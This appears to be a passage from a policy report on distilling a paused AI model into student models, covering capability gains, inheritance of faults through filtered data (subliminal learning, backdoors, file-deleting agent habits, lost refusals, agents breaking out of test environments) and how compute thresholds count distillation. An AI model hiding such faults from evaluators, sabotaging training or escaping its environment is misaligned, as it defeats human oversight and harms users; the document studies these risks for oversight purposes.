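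In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) doubt that the capacity gap matters much when choosing a teacher. Earlier studies had kept only the problems that both the weak and the strong teacher solved, which removed the strong teacher's main advantage. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase instead used every correct answer from each teacher. They tested students on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average.

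Fine-tuning consistently helped on 11 of the 15 tasks when the teachers differed in size (14 against 72 billion parameters), and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of those 11 tasks but in only two of the 10. Eight of 11 is a high share given the paper's headline claim that the gap doesn't dominate. Its narrower advice, to use the more accurate teacher when the difference in accuracy is large, holds up better. The more accurate teacher helped mostly by supplying more correct answers, 1.3 to 1.8 times as many on the two clearest tasks. Most results come from a single run with about 100 test questions per task.

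The capacity gap is therefore a weak safeguard during a pause, because it mainly affects small students and the students of most concern are large. A developer that wants a small student can first distill the paused model into a medium-sized model, then use that model as the small student's teacher.

### Losses and narrow gains

Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that distillation often makes the student worse. They repeated an earlier study's experiments on five mathematics tests and added each student's score before distillation, which the earlier study lacked. In most configurations, students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters scored lower after fine-tuning on a teacher's correct solutions than before. These students had already been through extensive post-training, while most of DeepSeek's students started as base models with far more room to improve. Fine-tuning an already strong student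 on a paused model's answers may therefore not improve it.

Part of the explanation may be that too much of the training goes into making the student sound like its teacher. On-policy distillation scales each update by the difference between the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to a token. Fang and colleagues found that this difference was, on average, 3.5 times as large for words of style and formatting as for mathematical content.

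Fine-tuning can also damage skills outside the subject. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, correct answers about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat into the data limited the loss, and on-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then restored the score to 83%, with 41% on the documents. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own output also made it worse at following instructions, so the damage can occur without a different model as the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in models that learn from a copy of themselves that can see the solution. Across five reasoning models, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

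When distillation works, the gain may be limited to tasks similar to the training data. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME mathematics problems as GPT-4o, but it scored 16 points lower on science questions and solved about half as many programming problems. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) also notes that on-policy distillation can generalize unevenly across capabilities. A mathematics score is therefore weak evidence of whether a student has acquired the ability that caused a pause.

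The student's base model also limits how much capability it gains. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same samples, and the smaller one scored higher on AIME, 72.6% against 70.0%. Thinking Machines considers the results of reinforcement learning easy to distill and those of pre-training very hard. If so, a cheap distillation run can transfer a paused model's methods, but the student must already have broad knowledge from an earlier, larger and more expensive run.

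### Students that pass their teachers

A student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation usually scores no higher than the paused model, according to *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026). But developers have several ways to get past this limit.

The simplest way for a student to exceed its teacher's average is rejection sampling, which keeps only the teacher's correct answers for training. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on a typical attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. This gap suggests how far a student might improve on R1's average, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show a student reaching 90%.

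Checking the student's own attempts has produced clearer evidence. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained small models to act as agents on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. One student, a small Gemma model, began at 16.5% success, while its 31-billion-parameter teacher scored 68.9%. The student reached 82.8% partway through on-policy distillation, then fell to 73.7% by the end.

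Zhong's team traced the rise and fall to two effects. The teacher quickly corrected the student's bad decisions, but it also slowly trained away good decisions that the teacher would not have made. For a while, the student had both the teacher's corrections and its own strengths. The team then changed the training so that it no longer penalized choices in successful attempts for differing from the teacher's. With that change, students finished up to 20 points above their teachers, and the only extra information required was whether each attempt had succeeded.

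These students had practiced on thousands of household tasks like those in the test, while the teacher was a general model with fixed weights. The students therefore surpassed the teacher in one narrow field, but that narrowness would not be very reassuring if the field were hacking. The result also matters for testing, because an evaluator who examines only the final version of a student could miss a better one that the developer saved halfway through training.

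Fang and colleagues trained, without using a checker, an 8-billion-parameter student that exceeded its 30-billion-parameter teacher's 73.8% average in mathematics. The teacher determines only whether a token should become more or less likely. The size of the change depends on how far the student has already moved from its base model. A 1.7-billion-parameter student also improved, to 53.1%, but remained more than 20 points below the same teacher.

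Several teachers can also produce a student better than any one of them. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a student of three specialists, all with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the best specialist on five of nine tests in logic, programming and mathematics. *Learning beyond Teacher* describes a student that beat both of its teachers in their own fields, after training that exaggerated the teachers' corrections. This method does not work reliably. When Fang and colleagues tried it with a different teacher, the student scored 44.4%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

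More often, a student approaches its specialist teachers without surpassing them. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) closed 91.5% of the gap between student and teachers in one setting and 98.0% in another. Yet a model that nearly matches one specialist in mathematics and another in programming is more capable overall than either. A rule that compares a student with each teacher separately would not measure this overall gain.

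Finally, the developer can use reinforcement learning after distillation. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student from 72.6% to 79.7%, level with R1. The Qwen team's 235-billion-parameter flagship, which had started its reasoning training on a smaller model's solutions, rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on the same test in 170 steps of reinforcement learning.

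*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Most were not significantly better than the original student, and two that improved on AIME 2024 did not improve significantly on AIME 2025. Only one showed robust gains across the tests. The larger models may have made better use of the extra training, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single problem changes a score by more than three points.

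### Estimating the gain from a proposed run

The experiments become comparable once their results are expressed as the share of the gap that training closed:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

| Student and training | Before | After | Teacher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, on-policy distillation from a 30B teacher (six mathematics tests) | 25.0 | 43.2 | 73.8 | 37% |
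| 1.7B, on-policy distillation from a 4B teacher (same tests) | 25.0 | 42.9 | 62.0 | 48% |
| 32B, fine-tuning on 920 R1 answers (AIME 2024) | 16.8 | 61.2 | 79.8 | 70% |
| 32B, fine-tuning on 800,000 R1 samples (AIME 2024) | 16.8 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 89% |
| Small Gemma model, on-policy distillation, final version (ALFWorld) | 16.5 | 73.7 | 68.9 | 109% |

The two AIME rows combine scores from different papers, so they are approximate. All the teachers are also weaker than the models a pause would stop. An evaluator can still estimate the gain as follows.

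1. Choose tests of the abilities that led to the pause, and add a few on unrelated subjects to see how broad the gain is. Use problems that are newer than the training data of both models.

2. Score the paused model and the untrained student on these tests under the same conditions. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest a gap of 30 points, measured with a few worked examples in the prompt, as a rough sign that fine-tuning on written answers will help. On three tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points it did not help reliably. They did not test on-policy distillation, so a small gap doesn't clear a run that uses it.

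3. Multiply the gap by the shares from the most similar experiments. If the student scores 20% and the paused model 80%, shares of 37% to 89% give an estimate of 42% to 73%.

4. Raise the upper end if the developer plans to check answers automatically, combine several teachers or add reinforcement learning. In that case the paused model's success rate over many attempts is a better guide to the upper end than its average.

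5. Estimate what the student would gain without the paused model. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gained about 56 points, and the same base model gained about 30 from reinforcement learning alone. Only the difference is attributable to the teacher.

6. Have the developer run a pilot on about a thousand of the paused model's answers, and test several saved versions of the student. The pilot may already show most of the gain, as it would have with the 920 answers from R1. To project further, repeat it with larger samples. In the fine-tuning runs by Thinking Machines, scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, but only after the first 50,000 to 100,000.

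## Check whether the student inherits the fault that caused the pause

A student that gains the paused model's skill may also gain the behavior that got the model paused. In the earlier example, agents kept breaking out of their test environments. A student trained on the paused model's answers to mathematics problems might do the same, even if no answer mentions breaking out. A student can also keep dangerous skills but lose the refusals and other safeguards that it or its teacher had. An estimate of the student's skill does not reveal either problem.

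### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues named the first effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). OpenAI has since withdrawn the fine-tuning service they used for their main experiments, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on models with public weights. The design has five steps:

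1. The researchers give a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, by fine-tuning it or by adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. Cloud's team also had it write code and worked reasoning.
3. A filter discards answers that refer to the trait or break the required format. The repeat generated 30,000 answers per teacher and kept 10,000.
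4. A student that starts from the same model trains on those answers. A control student trains on number lists from the same model without the trait.
5. Both students answer neutral questions, such as what their favorite animal is.

Comparing against the control separates the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of training on numbers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers about politicians, while the student of a teacher prompted to favor Trump named him in about 78%. Reading the data would not have helped an inspector, since a simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's number lists from the control's (it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance).

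The effect varied a lot. Students of the dog, elephant and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did, lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

Cloud's team attributes the effect to the shared starting point, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In simplified form, suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and a little training moves the teacher by Δ<sub>T</sub>. On any input x, their outputs now differ by about J(x)Δ<sub>T</sub>, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by

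Δ<sub>S</sub> = η J(x)<sup>⊤</sup> J(x) Δ<sub>T</sub>, so Δ<sub>S</sub> · Δ<sub>T</sub> = η ‖J(x) Δ<sub>T</sub>‖² ≥ 0

where η is the step size. The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is about. If Δ<sub>T</sub> was a step that strengthened a preference for owls, a student step with a positive product strengthens it too, to first order.

The argument covers only one small step, and it fails if the two models start from different weights. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because that teacher's weights never changed. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the prompt works much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The paper also cites a finding that most of the transfer disappears if training skips the rare positions where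 teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing its weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so avoiding LoRA doesn't rule out transfer.

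Nief's team also found that how often a student showed its teacher's preference depended strongly on the prompt, which matters more for testing. One student of a wolf-preferring teacher mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 0.9% under a different one, so an evaluator who tried only the second prompt would have cleared the student.

### When the base models differ

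Early results suggested that a student with a different base model was safe. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes tests of whether three animal preferences transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, in either direction. None of the six students showed a clear gain in the preference.

Tang's team ran many more combinations and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. All these students trained on number lists.

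| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was usually much weaker when the student and teacher had different base models, but one such student in the third row still gained 61 points. The largest gains across Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so a normal run may transfer less.

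On-policy distillation is less reassuring. When the teacher scored the student's own text, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and Tang's team found that they did not consistently transfer better between pairs that shared a model. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which reach the student even if no animal appears in the text. The models were mostly very small, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colors.

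### Harmful advice and deleted files

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a fault closer to one that might cause a pause. They fine-tuned models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them to teach fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. Another AI model removed any harmful answers from the teacher-written training data. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but harmful answers afterward. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

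| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on answers | On-policy distillation | Matching all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

Restricting the data to mathematics reduced the transfer, even with six times as many examples, but didn't stop it. In on-policy distillation, filtering the student's own text made no difference. Harmful answers still reached 21.8% when the students trained on the mathematics dataset's reference solutions and the teachers supplied only probabilities. A developer could therefore pass on a fault without using any text the paused model wrote.

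Agents can pick up habits in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks. They discarded every plan that matched any of 25 deletion-related patterns or named a destructive tool. A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

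Part of that increase did not come from the habit, since a control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same tasks, reached 6.9%. The difference also appeared in a simulation where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. There, 33.9% of the student's sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive on average, at 25.5% against 16.2%, though one of its three training runs showed the opposite.

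Dang and colleagues then had an AI auditor read the filtered plans. The auditor removed one of 1,200, and the student picked up the habit as before. The researchers suspect that the filter itself may transmit the habit. The filter had discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks may have conveyed information that no single plan contained. They could not confirm this.

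*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and a backdoor (a behavior that appears only after a trigger) also passed to students, although the students never matched their teachers. Dang's team tried a trigger too, but their students did not pick it up. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's hidden trait reached a student through scores alone, so limiting a paused model to grading does not rule out transfer. The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with a color preference sometimes strengthened a student's preference for another color more than for the teacher's preferred color.

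### Safeguards that the student loses

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little of their teachers' safety training. It gives no measurements, but other sources do.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained models into smaller safety-trained models of the same families, using only harmless instructions. Afterward, the Gemma student complied with 51% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 16%, and the Llama student complied with 40% in another, up from 12%. Distillation was not the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, without a teacher, also raised compliance, to 53% for the Gemma student but only 23% for the Llama student.

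Formatting also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues left out the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, the Gemma student's figure rose only to 19%, and the student lost some usefulness. They attribute the loss to the student's format, but their figures for Gemma show a large loss only when both teacher and student used the markers.

A student trained on its teacher's refusals may not become safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to trick into giving harmful ones, although such tricks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. *DART* (2026) likewise describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found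 mixed effects. Distillation roughly doubled the rate of stereotyped answers to harmless prompts, from 4.9% to 10.5%, but made models better at protecting private information.

Askin's team reports a seemingly contrary result, in which well-behaved teachers brought misaligned students back close to normal. But those students were copies of a safety-trained model that had only recently become misaligned, and the researchers measured harmful advice, not compliance with dangerous requests. It may be easier to restore good behavior that a student once had than to instill it in a base model that never had it.

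### Distillation as a repair

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using distillation to remove a fault. Suppose a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and its developer worries that it now works against its overseers more generally. The developer could take the base model from before that stage, which presumably lacks the fault, and train it on the suspect model's outputs. The developer could choose tasks on which the suspect model behaves well and remove any remaining cheating. Filtering out the cheating this way may have been impossible in the original run, because many of the attempts that taught useful skills also involved some cheating.

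Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising and explains how they might fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out. The fault may also come from something other than the examples, for instance if training any capable model in this way tends to produce it. Or harmless examples may reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop the same internal structure. This last possibility looks a lot like subliminal learning, which is usually strongest when the student and teacher share a base model, as they do in Redwood's central case.

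Redwood also suggests questioning the student during training, because at some point it may understand that an example contains sabotage but not yet have learned to hide what it knows.

The best experimental evidence that distillation can repair a fault concerns abilities rather than motives. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing some ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The student learned English from the suppressed model, but with further training on Korean it picked up that language much more slowly than the suppressed model did.

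They also trained the original bilingual model to imitate one that had never seen Korean. Its outputs matched the other model's almost perfectly, yet it relearned Korean quickly. Two models can therefore behave alike in every test and still differ in what a little fine-tuning would bring out.

To save compute, Lee and colleagues started some students from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ<sub>start</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>suppressed</sub> + αβN

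N is random noise, β scales it, and α sets the damage, from none at 0 to complete replacement at 1. More damage made the unlearning more durable but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the student matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method also slowed relearning of dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, but it lowered a general knowledge score by about 5%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off.

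At frontier scale, 60% to 80% of a full training run would probably exceed any compute threshold strict enough to stop that run. The threshold would forbid the more thorough repair but allow a smaller run from the paused model's own base, which is more likely to pass on the fault. A drafter who wants the more thorough repair has to allow it explicitly.

### Evidence to request from the developer

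The judge should first find out where the student's starting weights came from. If they are an earlier version of the paused model, or share its pre-training, the judge should expect the student to inherit the fault until tests suggest otherwise. This includes the cheapest run available to many developers, which distills the paused model into an earlier version of itself from before reinforcement learning. Unrelated starting weights lower the risk when the student trains on written answers, but the judge should take little reassurance from them in on-policy distillation.

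The developer should also hand over its filtering rules and the discarded data, broken down by subject. The share discarded is informative because the filter used by Dang's team removed at least 39% of the biased teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. If a reader checks examples one at a time and finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the data is clean. If the paused model supplied probabilities or scores, text filters don't cover them, so the judge has to rely on tests of the student.

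Those tests should compare the student with its own starting model and, if possible, with a control student whose teacher lacked the fault. The tasks should give the student a chance to show the fault. Dang's student models nearly always obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, so a test using only such prompts would have missed the habit. The evaluator should let the student's actions take effect in a sealed environment, vary the system prompt, and test for faults other than the known one. The evaluator should also check whether the student refuses dangerous requests, both before and after training. If the developer says it has removed an ability, the evaluator should try to restore it with fine-tuning.

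A clean result for one student is weak evidence about another trained the same way. Three training runs of Dang's main experiment produced destructive rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so the judge should ask for results on the exact weights that the developer intends to use. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* shows that, if the developer used LoRA, an evaluator can also look for traits in the weight changes without access to the training data.

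The number of test sessions needed depends on how rare the fault is. If the paused model broke out of its environment once in 1,000 sessions, the student must complete about 3,000 sessions without a breakout before an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate is lower, because 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 0.05. A student that had inherited the fault in full would probably still complete 100 sessions without a breakout.

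## Count the compute behind the student

A compute threshold works only if the developer and the inspector agree on what to add up. For a student of a paused model, they could count the FLOP that updated the student's weights (student compute), the FLOP the teacher spent writing or scoring the training data (generation compute), and the FLOP that trained the teacher (upstream compute). The total of all three can be more than a thousand times larger than student compute alone.

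### Two rules of thumb

Most estimates start from two formulas:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Generation FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active for any one token, and D is the number of tokens. To process a token, a model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organization fills its public database of models, counts these as two FLOP. This step is called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six FLOP per active parameter per token.

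D is easy to get wrong. In the training formula, it includes every pass through the data, so a student that reads the same text three times uses three times the compute of a single pass, even though the teacher wrote the text only once. In the generation formula, it includes both what the teacher reads and what it writes, so a teacher that turns a 1,000-token web page into a 1,000-token exercise has processed about 2,000 tokens. The generation formula also applies to a teacher that only scores text or supplies probabilities for it.

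Both formulas leave out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, because the compute it uses depends on the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Erben and colleagues recommend a fuller formula if most of the training text runs to 100,000 tokens or more, as records of long agent sessions may.

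Larger errors come from using the wrong parameter count, N. Counting all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate its compute 18 times. Each frozen weight needs about four FLOP per token instead of six, because training doesn't compute an update for it. A student trained with a small LoRA adapter therefore takes about a third less compute than the formula gives.

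Erben and colleagues also suggest that for models with extremely coarse weights, which replace most multiplications with additions, the factor of six could fall as low as 0.16. A threshold in FLOP shouldn't use this number because it reflects energy savings, not fewer operations. The annex to their study counts all operations equally regardless of numerical precision, as does the Frontier Model Forum's brief on measuring training compute.

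An inspector who doesn't know the model's architecture can estimate from the hardware instead:

FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% in training. Across 23 models for which both methods were possible, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Hardware estimates are harder for generation, because chips usually achieve lower utilization when they produce text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* therefore assumes lower utilization for reinforcement learning than the 15% to 35% it assumes for pre-training.

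Regulators can tolerate errors of this size, which matter far less than the choice of what to count. The EU's guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

### One student and four totals

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. A paused model with 400 billion active parameters wrote all of them, and the paused model had itself trained on 100 trillion tokens. If we ignore the prompts, the formulas give:

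- Student compute: 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
- Generation compute: 2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
- Upstream compute: 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>14</sup> = 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Writing the data took more than four times as much compute as training on it. If the student reads each token once, the ratio is

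generation compute / student compute = N<sub>T</sub> / (3 × r × N<sub>S</sub>)

where N<sub>T</sub> and N<sub>S</sub> are the active parameters of the teacher and student, and r is the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps. Generation is therefore the larger item whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, even if the developer keeps everything. If the developer keeps only one sample in four, the teacher has to write 4 trillion tokens, and generation compute rises to 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

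| What the rule counts, if the developer keeps one sample in four | Total FLOP | Multiple of student compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student compute only | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |
| Student compute and generation of the samples kept | 9.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 |
| Student compute and generation of all samples | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 19 |
| All of the above and the teacher's training | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,350 |

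The run exceeds a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP only if the rule counts the teacher's training. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the run's legality would depend on whether the rule counts the compute used to generate discarded samples.

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, 1,000 of them would train the student in a little over five days, while training the teacher would have taken 100,000 of them about 69 days. If utilization falls to 10% during generation, writing the 4 trillion tokens would take 10,000 chips about 37 days. Generation is therefore the larger of the two jobs carried out during the pause, and an inspector who looks only for training would miss it.

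The developer may also have trained other students that it abandoned. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. It puts the share over roughly the following year at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If training the student also took a tenth of its project's compute, the whole project would have used about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This estimate is very rough, because the percentages measure money and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. The total already includes synthetic data, so adding the compute used to generate it would count some of that compute twice.

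Distillation can take very little compute when the student starts from an existing model. In the experiment with 920 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, the student trained on about eight million tokens. One pass through them takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and R1 used about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> to write them. Both figures are well below any plausible compute threshold. Nearly all the compute behind that student went into its own pre-training and R1's.

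A counting rule therefore has to specify whether a student's total includes the compute used to train its starting weights. Epoch AI's database includes it. Under a rule that does the same, a student that starts from an earlier version of the paused model is assigned most of the paused model's 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the rule covers the student without having to mention teachers.

In on-policy distillation, the student also generates text, which adds 2 × N<sub>S</sub> FLOP per token to the count. This step neither updates the student's weights nor uses the teacher, so a rule that lists only student training, teacher generation and upstream compute would leave it out.

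### What the published methods count

The Frontier Model Forum's count is the narrowest. The Forum treats separately trained models as one only if a developer later trains them together, at least in part. A paused teacher's weights stay fixed, so the teacher and student count as separate models, and the worked run comes to 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Forum also leaves out discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

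Developers often calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory. The Forum also excludes this recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable. By the same test, though, generation compute should count, since the teacher's answers make the student more capable. The compute used to generate discarded answers should count too, because rejection sampling gives the student better data.

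The Forum would also have developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. A developer that trained ten students from one base model during a pause might have to report only one of them.

Erben and colleagues count more, but their cutoff is hard to defend. They count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training.

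Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10<sup>11</sup>. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They include the search because the games suited the program at its current strength and would have been much less useful to another program.

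However, they leave out the compute used to generate text from a separate teacher and to train that teacher. They compare such text to a dataset written by people, since a developer can store it, sell it or train another model on it. They also want to treat companies that make such data and companies that buy it alike. They do count the compute a teacher spends supplying probabilities, which they list among the inputs that depend on the model in training. By their method, the worked run comes to 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if the paused model supplies text, but 9.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> if it supplies probabilities for the same trillion tokens.

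This distinction doesn't follow from their own test. A frozen teacher's probabilities for a fixed text, like the text it generates, don't depend on the student, and a developer can store and reuse both. On-policy distillation does meet the test, because the teacher scores what the student has just written. Applied consistently, the test would count the teacher's compute only in on-policy distillation. That wouldn't help someone drafting a pause rule, because it would leave out saved text and saved probabilities, which are the outputs a developer can stockpile.

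Erben and colleagues concede that the EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward a model's training compute. They also list distillation as a problem that still needs work.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) instead counts all the compute a project has used, including the teacher's training and the discarded branches, because developers could exploit exclusions. It describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer puts most of its compute into a teacher and reports only the student's. This method puts the worked run at more than 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

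Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions, and a pause would create problems for both. One covers the compute behind open resources that already existed. If this includes models with public weights, the compute behind a paused model that anyone can download would no longer count toward its students' totals, and the total for the worked run would fall back to 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP plus any failed runs. They attach a six-month exception to this exemption. Some such limit is necessary because a developer could otherwise publish its teacher's data the day before training on it and claim the exemption.

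The other exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two purposes are often hard to tell apart. They have the better argument here, because a developer that distills a paused model to remove its fault could claim the exemption even though the student would gain much of the paused model's skill.

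Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, mostly keep the compute count as it is and change what happens at the threshold. They consider distillation together with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one, which may go on to surpass them. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to train a new one, which needs 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent and two to five times less to surpass it.

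From such results they conclude that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they propose two remedies. A regulator could lower the threshold tenfold for any student trained in one of these ways, or it could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's size. The second remedy would also deal with what they call an "incognito" teacher, a large model that the developer never releases and uses only to train a smaller one for sale, but only if the regulator can find out about the teacher.

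In the worked run, the student uses 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Lowering the limit from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would still leave it a factor of 55 below the limit, whereas the rule about teachers would cover it immediately.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is also weak. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos infer it partly from how much smaller students are than their teachers, and size is a poor guide to compute. They list DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, as 40% smaller than its teacher, but its training took only 3% of the teacher's compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with policy researchers from Google DeepMind. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they rely on weren't designed to measure such savings.

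### Objections to counting the teacher

Counting upstream compute for every student counts the same FLOP many times. If the paused model teaches 100 students and each student's report includes the teacher's 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the total includes that compute 100 times. This would make a national compute budget unusable, but it doesn't affect a threshold, which compares one model at a time with a fixed limit.

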